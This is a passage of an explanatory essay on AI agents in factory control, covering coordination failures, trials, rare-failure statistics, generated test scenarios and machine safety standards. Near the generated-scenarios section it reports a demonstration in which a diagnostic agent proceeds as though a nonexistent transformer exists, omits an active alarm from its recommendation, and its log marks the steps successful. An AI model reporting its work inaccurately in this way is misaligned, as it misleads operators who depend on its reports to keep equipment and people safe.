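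These rules ensure that every agent can interpret every message and that no mill receives a job it didn't bid for. According to Smith, a late bid leads at worst to a poorer choice of contractor. But even a protocol that has been proved correct doesn't guarantee a good result on the plant floor. Two properly awarded jobs may still need the same trolley, and Smith left users the difficult work of deciding what goes into the slots.

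Holonic control organises agents by nesting them. A holon is both a whole and a part. For example, a furnace manages its own heaters and fans but also belongs to a hardening line. PROSA, a holonic design set out in *Reference architecture for holonic manufacturing systems* (1998), has holons for orders, products and resources, plus staff holons that give the others expert advice. Derigent, Cardin and Trentesaux explain in *Industry 4.0* (2020) that a holon's autonomy is its freedom to decide within the holarchy, the hierarchy that the holons form. A designer can fix that freedom in advance, or a higher holon can adjust it during production. For example, a supervisor can stop product holons from choosing a machine that is due for maintenance.

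Holons may negotiate directly, or they may be designed to interact indirectly by leaving digital marks in a shared environment for others to follow, much as ants leave scent trails. Indirect interaction can produce helpful behavior that nobody programmed. Derigent and colleagues give the example of products that avoid a broken machine and return to it after the repair, although no product holon contains a rule about breakdowns. They warn that unprogrammed behavior can also be inefficient or end in deadlock. If two milling machines each hold a finished part that has to go to the other machine next, and there is nowhere to put either part down, both will wait forever without breaking any rule.

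### Negotiation in open language

An agent built on a foundation model isn't limited to fixed messages, so the scheduling agent could offer to trade a furnace slot at two o'clock for one at four and the use of a trolley in between. But the other agent may misunderstand the offer. *Position* (2025), a paper on responsible multi-agent systems, points out that agents can conflict over how to interpret the same goal as well as over different goals. If the goal is to finish an urgent order as early as possible, one agent may count the order as finished when the last part leaves the mill, and another when the lorry leaves the gate.

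Zhang expects such factories to fail typically through "emergent coordination instability", in which each agent makes a locally reasonable choice but the choices combine badly. Classical multi-agent systems, according to Zhang, tend to fail through protocol deadlock and narrow scope. Zhang also warns that people may be unable to follow decisions that run through several agents over different periods.

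Few experiments have tested these predictions. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026), the survey that Zhang cites, found evidence of negotiation in only 3 of 88 publications. That is 39 percentage points below the share in an earlier survey of conventional industrial agents and digital twins. So hardly anyone has tested how well language models negotiate in industrial settings. The gap doesn't prove that they negotiate badly, because the two surveys used different selection criteria and most of the newer systems had few agents.

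NVIDIA (2026) describes its Factory Operations Blueprint as a system that avoids open negotiation between agents by putting one in charge. A factory manager agent directs specialists for inspection, robot fleets and root-cause analysis. In NVIDIA's example, a camera system on a circuit-board line raises an alert. The inspection agent checks the board again, the fleet agent arranges for a robot to take it to rework, and the root-cause agent writes a report with evidence and a recommended correction. Developers define which decisions an operator must review, and separate software enforces the agents' access rights. NVIDIA claims that a related planning system for rush orders, at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, can cut costs by up to 20 per cent. A single manager receives any conflicting requests, but it can resolve a conflict that arises through the physical process only if it also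 receives the relevant readings.

### Two agents correcting one temperature

Two agents that can each control a process alone can destabilize it when they act together. Suppose a furnace is too cold by *e* degrees, and an agent corrects a fraction *g* of the error at each step, leaving an error of (1 − *g*)*e*. If two agents read the same error and each correct the same fraction *g* at the same moment, the remaining error is (1 − 2*g*)*e*. The error shrinks over time only if the factor multiplying *e* is between −1 and 1, so *g* must be between 0 and 2 for one agent, but between 0 and 1 for two.

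At *g* = 1.2, each agent overcorrects a little. An agent acting alone multiplies the error by −0.2 and soon settles, but the pair multiplies it by −1.4, so the error grows. In the table, the furnace starts 10 degrees too cold, and negative numbers mean it is too hot.

| Step | Error with one agent | Error with both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −14 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −27.4 |
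| 4 | 0.016 | 38.4 |

Either agent would pass an acceptance test on its own, and so would any agent with a *g* between 1 and 2, yet two of them together would ruin the batch. Testing agents singly therefore can't establish that they are safe together. (Trading programs that react to the same price can amplify its movements in a similar way.)

The simplified model assumes that both agents read the same accurate sensor at the same instant, that each correction takes full effect before the next reading, and that the heaters have no maximum power. A real furnace would reach its heaters' maximum and swing between too hot and too cold instead of diverging without limit. If the agents took turns, each reading the temperature after the other's correction had taken effect, the error would shrink to 4 per cent of its size every round. Delay makes divergence more likely, and even a single agent will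 diverge at any *g* above 1 if it always works from a reading one step old. Engineers also tend to choose a *g* below 1.2. The example is therefore a poor guide to how a particular furnace will behave, but it refutes the assumption that agents which pass separately are safe together.

### A conflict of goals

Agents can also interfere with each other when they control different things. Suppose the scheduling agent brings an urgent batch of shafts forward so that milling ends at 14:00 and hardening can begin. Hardening takes five hours, and the lorry leaves at 19:30, so there are 30 minutes to spare.

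Suppose also that the plant now lets the maintenance agent reduce a mill's speed by 10 per cent when vibration rises. It does so at the start of the batch, so milling takes three hours and 20 minutes instead of three hours. The shafts reach the furnace at 14:20. The energy agent is allowed to delay a heating cycle by up to 20 minutes, and it delays this one until 14:40, when electricity becomes cheaper. Hardening ends at 19:40, and the shafts miss the lorry.

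Either delay alone would have left ten minutes to spare. The plant requires a planner's approval for anything that would move a delivery date, but each agent had checked only its own 20 minutes against the original plan, so neither requested approval. The agents may then make the delay worse. If the scheduling agent moves the remaining shafts from the slow mill to another mill, the extra load may raise that mill's vibration and cause the maintenance agent to slow it too.

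### Ownership, priority, simulation and limits

The simplest remedy is to give every setpoint (the target value for a quantity such as temperature) one owner. Other agents can send the owner requests but can't change the value. This solves the temperature problem, because only one correction reaches the furnace. It doesn't prevent the late shafts, because the job order, the mill speed and the heating start each had one owner already. Settings that affect the same result also need a single owner between them. If one agent owns the furnace temperature and another the fan speed, both still influence how fast the steel heats.

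A priority order handles the late shafts better. If the plant ranks safety first, then quality, delivery and energy, the energy agent has to give up its delay, and hardening ends at 19:20. This only works if something adds up the delays and detects the conflict. A strict ranking can also waste energy, because a plant that always has an urgent order will never save any, however small the gain in delivery time. Referring every conflict to a planner avoids this but can overload the planner when several agents send requests at once.

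Agents could instead argue their cases. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) adapts a method from electricity networks, where applications from different suppliers may request conflicting setpoints. Language-model agents can attach written reasons to their requests. A mediator can then weigh the reasons, or the agents can use them to negotiate directly. These reasons can cover considerations that a fixed ranking would miss. But Henkel and colleagues list sensitivity to the wording of prompts among the common limitations of industrial agents, so if the mediator is also a language model, a well-phrased request might beat a more important one.

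Joint simulation tests the agents together before they control the plant. *Factory-simulator* (2026) is a test environment that lets researchers vary how the agents are organised and what information they receive while the factory, events and objective stay fixed, so that researchers can trace differences in results to the organisation. A simulation of the example plant could easily have revealed the missed lorry. But if each of three agents has ten possible actions, there are 1,000 combinations at one step and a million over two, so engineers can test only a sample. And if the model omits the effect of fan speed on vibration, the simulation can't reveal problems caused by that effect.

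Limiting how fast each agent can change the process helps even when nobody has foreseen the interaction. Suppose each temperature agent may change the furnace temperature by at most 2 degrees per step. The error then falls from 10 to 6 to 2 and alternates between −2 and 2 indefinitely, so the limit keeps the instability small but doesn't remove it. Halving each agent's correction to *g* = 0.6 removes it, because the two corrections then add up to the 1.2 that was safe for one agent.

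The late shafts show that a limit often has to apply to the agents' combined effect. If the plant had capped the total delay from all agents at 30 minutes per batch, the energy agent could have added only ten minutes and the shafts would have left on the lorry. A plant can combine these measures: one owner for each group of related settings, a shared limit on effects that add up, a priority order for the remaining conflicts, and a joint simulation before it changes any agent.

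### Measured trials

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent trial, a simulation of a demonstration line at a small industrial laboratory. Modules around the line's six-sided conveyor place wooden blocks on a plate, inspect the result and deliver it. The trial compared three ways of organising control. In the first, a coordinator ran the conveyor and directed an agent for each module. In the second, the module agents messaged each other and moved plates along their own stretch of the conveyor. In the third, a single agent ran everything. Each arrangement attempted each of nine tasks ten times.

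| Task | Coordinator | Peer to peer | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five routine orders (average) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| One assembly module holds only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| An assembly module signals success but places no blocks | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| The conveyor signals success but the plate stays put | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Average of all nine tasks | 87% | 93% | 93% |

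The language model and the simulated factory were the same throughout, but the results on faults differed widely. With the defective blocks, the coordinator usually sent the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out, without trying the other assembly module. With the faulty conveyor, it could see all the routes and sent the plate around the other way. The peer agents each saw only part of the problem and had to pass on what they found. Ten runs are too few to distinguish 50 per cent from 40 per cent, but the larger gaps are unlikely to be chance. A plant that tested only the five routine orders would have found no difference between the arrangements.

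Köhle and colleagues used Gemma 4, a mid-sized open model that runs on one workstation, so a stronger model might have done better on the faults. Their simulation also leaves out sensor noise and network delays. They suggest an alternative in which agents write a production program and test it in simulation, and an engineer approves it before it runs on the real equipment. This would keep language models away from live machines.

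Evidence from physical equipment is thinner. The dissertation *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a multi-agent system on laboratory production hardware. In planning, 88 per cent of tasks were executable, and control accuracy reached 95 to 100 per cent after the researchers trained the models further on the task. Although high for a laboratory, these figures are low for a production line, where a controller with 95 per cent accuracy would fail many times a shift.

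Companies report larger deployments, but mostly without enough detail to check them. In a vendor's announcement, Yokogawa (2025) describes several coordinated agents that directly control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) and don't use language models. Engineers trained them on a simulator, checked their reliability, and then introduced them in three phases through the existing control system, which kept its safety functions. Yokogawa reports initial savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5 per cent in power, with far fewer manual interventions. A gas plant runs one continuous process and differs in many ways from a gear factory, but the trial shows that several learning agents can control live equipment under some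 conditions.

Midea, a Chinese appliance maker, has 14 agents covering 38 areas of work at its washing-machine plant in Jingzhou, according to *Chinese Home Appliance Giant Midea Receives World's First AI Agent Factory Certification* (Dou, 2025). The "AI agent factory" certificate came from an agency that certifies records, so it isn't an independent measure of performance or safety. KrASIA's *Midea's "AI agent factory" signals a new model for global manufacturing* repeats a claim that the agents raised efficiency by more than 80 per cent on average. The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of efficiency.

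### Failures with a common cause

Agents that depend on the same thing can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. All the agents in the trial by Köhle and colleagues used the same model, graphics processor, message broker (the program that passes messages between them) and record of the factory's state. The peer-to-peer arrangement had no coordinator whose failure would stop production, but a broker crash would still have cut off every agent. The agents also competed for the processor, which helped make this arrangement the slowest of the three.

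A shared cause matters most when one agent is supposed to check another. Suppose each of two agents misses 10 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, both will miss 1 per cent of faults. If a fifth of each agent's misses have a shared cause, both will miss about 2.6 per cent (2 per cent from the shared cause and 0.64 per cent by coincidence). If they always make the same mistakes, both will miss 10 per cent, and the second agent adds nothing. Two copies of one language model with the same data may be closer to the last case than one would expect from their separate roles.

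Sensors can cause the same problem. If a furnace probe has drifted three degrees low, every agent that uses it will work from the wrong temperature, and their agreement is no evidence that the reading is right. Checking with a different model doesn't help, but a second probe or a calculation from the heaters' power use might. If the network fails, the PLCs can continue with the last approved settings, as long as those are safe to leave unattended. A plant can also update its agents on different nights, so that a bad model update affects only one of them.

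### Agents from different companies

A plant can test its own agents together, but it may not be able to test them with a supplier's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides deployments into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. With each successive tier, more of the necessary controls lie outside the organisation that deploys the agents.

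The example plant would enter the federated tier if it let the furnace maker's remote agent adjust the heaters. The maker might refuse to disclose how its agent works, and the plant might refuse to share its order book, so neither could simulate the two companies' agents together. The contract would then have to provide some of the safeguards. It could state which company may change each setpoint, require notice before a model update, and give the plant a record of every change and the right to disconnect the agent.

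Bidding also changes when the bidders have different owners. Smith designed the contract net for computers that cooperate on a problem, but a supplier's agent might bid for more jobs than it can do, then complete only the most profitable ones. Later versions of the protocol address this by charging contractors that withdraw.

Some interactions between agents cannot be controlled by a contract between two companies. Suppose energy agents at hundreds of factories wait for the price of electricity to fall at 14:40. If they all start their furnaces then, they create a new peak in demand. Reid and colleagues stress that such failures can lie beyond any single organisation's controls. A plant could stagger its own furnaces, but only the grid operator, the regulator or the factories acting together could stagger start times across the other plants.

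## Rare failures and scarce evidence

A plant needs examples of the failures its agents are supposed to catch, whether it tests them singly or together, and a well-run plant has few. A rare event is a failure or plant condition so infrequent that the plant's records hold few or no examples. A model then has little to learn from, and a manager who has to approve an agent can't tell whether it would handle the failure or just has not encountered it.

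### Three kinds of rare failure

The example plant faces three kinds of rare failure, and each calls for different evidence:

- known failures with few records: the bearings of four furnace fans have seized in ten years;
- known failures that this plant has never had: the fans' maker warns that a blade can crack and break off, but no blade has done so here;
- failures that nobody has listed: a new cleaning fluid leaves a film on the steel that weakens the hardened surface, and no manual mentions the problem.

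The four seized bearings give engineers a rough idea of the warning signs, but four cases are too few to show how much those signs vary. For the broken blade, the plant has to rely on evidence from physics or from other plants. Nobody has evidence about the cleaning fluid, so the plant can only hope that a person or an agent notices something odd and doesn't explain it away.

Some diagnostic methods allow for cases that match no known fault. Engineers use the Rogers ratio method to identify faults in electrical transformers from gases dissolved in the oil. The method converts three gas ratios into a code, and if the code matches none of the listed patterns, the result is "undetermined". A language model has no such fixed category unless someone gives it one, and it may label an unfamiliar pattern as a familiar fault.

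### How good maintenance hides failures

*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), produced at United Airlines for the US Department of Defense, distinguishes functional failures, in which equipment stops doing its job, from potential failures, which are detectable signs that a functional failure is about to happen. Much scheduled maintenance consists of looking for potential failures, or overhauling or discarding parts before they reach an age limit. When this works, the functional failure doesn't happen, so it never appears in the records.

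Suppose the plant replaces every fan bearing after 8,000 hours. After 40 replacements, its work orders list 40 removals and no seizures. Statisticians call such data censored because each bearing lasted at least 8,000 hours, but nobody knows whether it would have lasted 8,100 or 30,000. Replacing parts on a warning sign also censors the data. If technicians change a bearing whenever its vibration reaches 4.5 mm/s, the work orders don't show whether or when it would have seized.

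A maintenance agent trained on these work orders therefore learns when technicians replace bearings, not when bearings fail. An agent looking for savings could note that no bearing has failed and recommend replacing them every 16,000 hours, and the data would contain no evidence against it.

Failure data becomes scarcer as maintenance improves. According to Reliabilityweb's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance and Enterprise Asset Management Systems (EAM)*, collecting it on purpose would mean running equipment in ways that defeat the purpose of maintenance, and critical failures would still be too few for much statistical study. That is a good reason not to let furnaces fail, but technicians can gather information more cheaply by measuring the wear on each bearing they remove, or by running a few old ones on a test rig until they seize.

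Age limits also improve safety less than one might expect. Nowlan and Heap held that age limits have little or no effect on the overall failure rate of a complex item, one that can fail in many ways, unless one way of failing dominates. A plant that replaces such items by age loses information about how they fail and gains little safety in return.

Where information is missing, their method starts with conservative decisions and revises them as operating experience comes in. For the bearings, the agent could be allowed to shorten the replacement interval by itself but need an engineer's approval to lengthen it. The engineer might extend the interval from 8,000 to 9,000 hours, then inspect the first bearings removed at 9,000 hours before extending it again.

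### What a clean record proves

Suppose the energy agent has adjusted the fans in 300 heating cycles without spoiling a batch. Let *p* be the probability that a cycle spoils one. If the cycles are independent, the probability of *n* cycles without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

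(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. The result, called the rule of three, is that 3/*n* is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability after *n* cycles without a failure. For 300 cycles, the bound is 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, 300 cycles without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

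The rule is best known from medicine. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact bound at 95 per cent confidence as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten cycles, the exact bound is 26 per cent and the rule gives 30 per cent, but by 300 cycles the two are almost the same.

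If the plant runs ten heating cycles a day, strong claims take a long time to support:

| Cycles without a failure | Upper bound on failure probability | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3 days |
| 300 | 1% | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 8 years |

Even these bounds are too optimistic if the cycles depend on one another. Suppose the 300 cycles ran in 30 groups of ten, and the cycles in each group shared the same steel, fan settings and probe calibration, so that all ten would succeed or fail together. The plant then has 30 independent trials, and the bound is 10 per cent instead of 1.

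A change of conditions also weakens the evidence. Three hundred cycles with small gears in winter provide little evidence about heavy shafts in August. The bound applies to conditions like those in the record, and an engineer has to judge whether the next batch will run under similar conditions.

Software is the hardest condition to hold constant. If the plant replaces the agent's model every month, each version runs for only about 300 cycles, so counting failures alone cannot show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Engineers can argue that a small update leaves most of the old evidence valid, and can rerun old cases to support this, but the argument then depends on their understanding of the software as well as on the count. With a self-evolving agent, the top level on Ren and colleagues' scale, it is unclear when one version ends and the next begins, so engineers cannot determine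 *n*.

A clean record also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for failures. When a medical trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the plant tests the hardness of one gear per batch, "no spoiled batches" means only that none of the tested gears was soft.

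### Why most alarms are false

Rare failures also make good detectors look much better than they are. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 machines every hour, or 24,000 times a day, and one of those checks coincides with a real fault. The detector catches 95 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of healthy machines. On an average day, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
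|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Healthy | 239.99 | 23,759.01 | 23,999 |

About 240 alarms a day are false, and 0.4 per cent of all alarms are real. A technician who checked every alarm would visit about 250 machines for each fault found, and few people would keep doing that for long.

Overall accuracy, the share of checks that are correct, is 99 per cent. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.996 per cent, so a useless detector would rank above a flawed but working one. Averaging the success rates on faulty and healthy machines gives a more sensible ranking, with 97 per cent for the working detector and 50 per cent for the silent one, but it still doesn't show how many alarms are false.

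The detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is only 0.4 per cent, which reveals the problem. Readers also need its recall, the share of faults it catches, because a detector could have high precision if it flagged only the most obvious fault of the year. The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four cells of the table into a number from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This detector scores 0.06. For a plant manager, the clearest measures are probably false alarms per day and missed faults per year, shown together.

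For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 25,000. If faults last for several hours, the detector could instead wait for two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would cut them to about 2.4 a day while catching 90 per cent of faults within two checks. But a loose sensor will probably give the same bad reading an hour later, so the improvement would be smaller.

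### Failures in public factory data

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *SECOM* (2008), a public dataset from a semiconductor process, shows how rare failures can be in real production data. It lists 1,567 production units with 591 features each, and 104 of the units, or 6.6 per cent, failed their tests. The best baseline published with the data caught 59 per cent of the failures and correctly passed 74 per cent of the good units. About one in seven of its alarms was real, and its overall accuracy was about 73 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for passing every unit.

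Bosch released a much larger set in 2016 for a public competition. *Towards Industry 4.0* (Nikolova, Lameski and colleagues, 2023) reports that 6,879 of its 1,183,747 parts failed, or 0.58 per cent. Fraunhofer IPT (2019), a German institute for production technology, gives the same total in its inventory of public datasets. *Using Big Data to Enhance the Bosch Production Line Performance* (Mangal and Kumar, 2017) gives a total 940 parts higher, which is probably an error and barely changes the failure rate.

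The records contain nearly 7,000 failures, but Mangal and Kumar found more than 7,100 different routes through the stations, so there is less than one failure per route on average. The records also span about two years, during which factory conditions could change. Mangal and Kumar expected separate models for each product family to do better, but they trained a single model for all of them.

Their model had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.718. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen failed part a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Because the AUC doesn't depend on how common failures are, it doesn't measure the number of false alarms. To catch about half the failures, inspectors would have to check the fifth of all parts that the model rated riskiest, which is more than 200,000 parts.

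Mangal and Kumar therefore chose the alarm threshold that gave the best Matthews coefficient, 0.227, at which the model flagged only 3,235 parts. Given the number of failures, these figures imply that about 1,100 of the flagged parts were truly bad, so a third of the alarms would be real. That is far better than in the worked example, but the model would miss about 84 per cent of the failures. Adding more time-based features raised the coefficient on the competition's test data from 0.215 to 0.407.

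Nikolova and colleagues report an AUC of 0.997 on the same Bosch data and call the result promising for real production. That figure almost certainly overstates what the model can do. They had balanced the data by duplicating records of failed parts and discarding records of good ones. When they ran the model on 1,183,748 unlabelled parts, it flagged 60,028 of them, or 5.07 per cent. If those parts failed at the same rate as the labelled ones, at least 53,000 of the alarms were false.

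One likely reason is that their features included the number of failures in the next 1, 10 and 24 hours, which nobody could know at the time. If they balanced the data before splitting off the test set, copies of one failed part may also have ended up in both the training and test sets. A buyer who asked only for the AUC would have chosen this model over Mangal and Kumar's. The buyer would have discovered the problem by asking how many parts the model flags on ordinary production, with no rebalancing.

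Both datasets record defective products rather than machine failures. Data on serious equipment failures are usually much scarcer, because a factory that makes a million parts in a couple of years may own only ten furnace fans.

### Training on normal data

Engineers can do without examples of failures by training a model only on normal readings and having it flag any that look different. This method, called anomaly detection, is the only remedy here that can catch a type of failure nobody has listed.

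This method still produces false alarms. If engineers set the threshold so that the most extreme 1 per cent of normal readings trigger an alarm, they are accepting the 240 false alarms a day. Watching more signals makes this worse. With ten independent signals, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, about 9.6 per cent of checks on healthy machines will trigger at least one alarm.

An anomaly detector can't show whether an unusual reading is harmful. A healthy furnace fan running in cold gas may produce readings as unusual as those from a fan with a failing motor. It also can't detect a failure that leaves the measured signals unchanged. The film from the new cleaning fluid affects neither temperature nor vibration, so the detector would raise no alarm while the gears came out soft. If a fan was already damaged when engineers collected the training data, the detector will classify the damage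 as normal.

### Simulated and deliberate failures

Engineers can use physics to simulate failures that a plant has never had. Suppose 20 grams of scale builds up on one blade of a large fan, 0.4 metres from the shaft. The unbalanced force is the mass times the radius times the square of the angular speed. At 25 turns a second it is about 200 newtons, and its direction rotates with the fan. A simulation can apply this force to a model of the fan and its base and calculate the vibration that a sensor would record. Engineers can then vary the mass, speed and base to produce thousands of labelled faults without touching the fan. If the energy agent slows the fan to 80 per cent of full speed, the force falls to 64 per cent of its full-speed value, which can disguise the fault. Engineers can also use faults simulated at lower speeds to train a detector to recognise the problem.

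Researchers often use simulated data, such as NASA's dataset of simulated turbofan engine wear, which Fraunhofer IPT includes in its list of public datasets. But a simulation contains only the failures and physical effects that engineers put into it, so it can't reveal a failure they left out. It also can't show how often a failure happens, because engineers choose the number of examples. A detector that learns to recognise a fault from clean simulated signals may miss it in noisy data from a real sensor. These limits are a good reason to introduce simulator-trained agents to the live process in phases, as engineers did at the Fadhili gas plant.

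Engineers can cause failures on purpose when the failures are cheap. *PyScrew* (West and Deuse, 2025) provides six datasets from industrial screw-driving experiments, covering more than 34,000 operations. Such experiments include real friction and sensor noise, which a simulation may lack. However, they cover only the faults that the researchers chose to create, and the method doesn't extend to furnaces, which are too expensive to wreck repeatedly.

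### Pooling records across plants

A failure that is rare at one plant may be fairly common across an industry. If a fan blade breaks once in 200 years of operation, a plant with ten fans will have one break every 20 years on average, and a hundred such plants will have five a year. The fan's maker is well placed to collect records of these breaks if its customers will share them. Companies that want to keep their failures confidential can instead train a model jointly, each on its own data, and exchange only the changes to the model, but this makes the underlying records harder for anyone to check.

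Pooling data across plants can hide one plant's higher failure rate. Suppose the hundred plants each run ten fans for three years without a broken blade. By the rule of three, those 3,000 fan-years put the average failure rate below 0.1 per cent a year. But if one plant near the sea has corroded blades that break at a rate of 5 per cent a year, its ten fans would still have about a 21 per cent chance (0.95^30) of running for three years without a break. The pooled bound would still hold for the average fan, but it would understate the coastal plant's failure rate by a factor of 50.

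Pooled records also cannot reveal a failure that arises from one plant's own combination of machines, software and habits, such as when three agents' small delays add up and a shipment misses its lorry. The plant depends on its own tests to find such failures.

### Generated scenarios

The newest remedy is to have a language model write the test cases. Writing them by hand, as experts did for the original AssetOpsBench, is slow and must be redone for each type of machine. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* automates the work for electrical transformers, like the one where power enters the example plant.

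The system first builds a profile of the transformer from research papers, the available sensors and the diagnostic tools that an agent can call. It then divides the planned number of scenarios among subjects such as sensor data, failure modes and work orders. Finally, a language model writes the scenarios, and a series of checks rejects or repairs those that refer to an unavailable sensor, repeat an earlier case or can't be solved with the tools.

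In one generated task, an agent must compare two gases in the transformer's oil over five days, substitute oxygen data if the carbon dioxide data are missing, and predict the next work order. The system can also generate negative scenarios, such as a question about a machine that doesn't exist, to test whether an agent reports that it can't answer.

With all its optimisations, the system produced 50 scenarios in about 51 seconds, compared with 408 seconds for the unoptimised version. Most of the saving came from reusing a stored profile. When both versions had to build the profile from scratch, the optimised one took 269 seconds. Average quality was about the same, at 74.2 points out of 100 for the optimised version and 73.8 for the unoptimised one.

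The quality score measures realism less well than its name suggests. Basic checks of format and variety account for 20 points, and a language model's opinion for 30. The other 50 depend on a trial run in which an agent attempts the scenario, with points for a plausible answer, suitable tools and few errors. A realistic scenario that the agent fails would therefore tend to lose points, even though a test of rare failures needs such scenarios. No human experts rated the scenarios, and the researchers didn't compare them with real transformer failures.

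In the paper's demonstrations of the diagnostic tools, a user asks about the winding temperature of a transformer called TX1. The agent looks up the equipment on the site, finds only "Chiller 6", and carries on as if TX1 were there. The tool then reports an active alarm but rates the risk as low. The agent recommends routine maintenance without mentioning the alarm, and the log marks both steps as successful.

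In another demonstration, the transformer's oil contains 16,684 parts per million of ethylene, which engineers would normally take as a sign of severe overheating. Yet the health tool, a model trained on labelled transformer data, rates the transformer's condition as "Good". Both cases could pass a trial run that checks only for completed steps and plausible answers.

Generated scenarios are most useful for known failures that a plant has never had, because the research literature often describes such failures. The scenarios can't show how often a failure happens, or whether real sensor readings would show the signs described. They are also unlikely to include a failure that appears in neither the literature nor the language model's training data.

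The example plant could test a scenario generator on its few real failures. Engineers would withhold the records of the four seized bearings, generate scenarios for the same fans, and check whether any resembles what happened. Four cases are too few to prove that the generator works, but if it missed all four, the plant would have a strong reason not to rely on it for the broken blade.

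## Physical harm and the separate safety system

A seized bearing at the example plant ruins a fan and perhaps a batch of gears, but a robot that fails to stop can kill someone, and no plant can collect examples of that failure to learn from. Factories therefore use a separate safety system to prevent injuries, one simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. If that system works, safety may not depend on how well anyone understands the AI that runs production.

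### How functional safety works

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. Its basic unit is the safety function, which brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular dangerous event threatens. A safe state is one in which the machine can do no harm; for a robot, that usually means standing still.

IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, explains how engineers apply ISO 13849, the most widely used standard for protective controls on machines. For a robot that loads a mill in the example plant, the work would go roughly like this:

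- Identify the hazard: the arm could crush someone against the mill. Engineers consider every mode of use, including cleaning and clearing faults, and assume at first that the machine has no protection at all.
- Assign a safety function: if they can't design the hazard away, they might install a light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening. When someone breaks a beam, the robot stops, and it stays stopped until a person outside the cell resets it.
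- Set its reliability: engineers ask whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are often in the danger zone and whether they could get out of the way. Here the injury could be fatal, people enter seldom and nobody can dodge a fast arm, which leads to Performance Level d, the second highest of five.
- Prove it: they calculate how often the function will fail dangerously, compare the result with the required level, and test the finished equipment against its specification.

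A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone, such as when a relay sticks closed and keeps the robot powered. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic protective systems, grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 13849 uses five performance levels (PL), and Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists their limits. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to each upper limit.

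| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 | Failure-free machine-years needed to show it by operation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | PL a | none | 3.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | PL b | SIL 1 | 34 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c | SIL 1 | 114 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | PL d | SIL 2 | 342 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | PL e | SIL 3 | 3,420 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | SIL 4 (not used for machinery) | 34,200 |

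To show that the robot's safety function fails less than once in a million hours, the plant would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years of continuous operation. A manufacturer running 342 identical robots could accumulate those hours in a year, but only if nobody changed anything relevant in that time.

Engineers avoid the wait by calculating the rate from the parts. Suppose a single channel of relays and wiring fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which puts it in PL c. The engineers add a second channel that can also stop the robot, and a daily test that finds any fault. If the channels fail independently, the robot loses both only when they fail within the same day, and the rate falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ an hour. But if 2 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as overheating, the rate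 is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, which is still good enough for PL e but more than 700 times the rate for independent failures. ISO 13849 therefore has a points system for measures against common causes, and a two-channel design needs at least 65 points out of 100.

This calculation covers only random hardware failures. Design mistakes and software bugs are systematic faults, which recur under the same conditions, and no supplier can list a failure rate for them on a data sheet. Engineers control such faults with strict rules for writing, reviewing and testing software. An AI model's errors are also systematic, but the model gets its behavior from data rather than from a written specification, so engineers have much less to review it against. They therefore can't calculate a failure rate that would place an agent in the table, and demonstrating one through operation could take centuries.

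### Stopping distances

ISO 13855 is the standard for how far a light curtain must be from the danger. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

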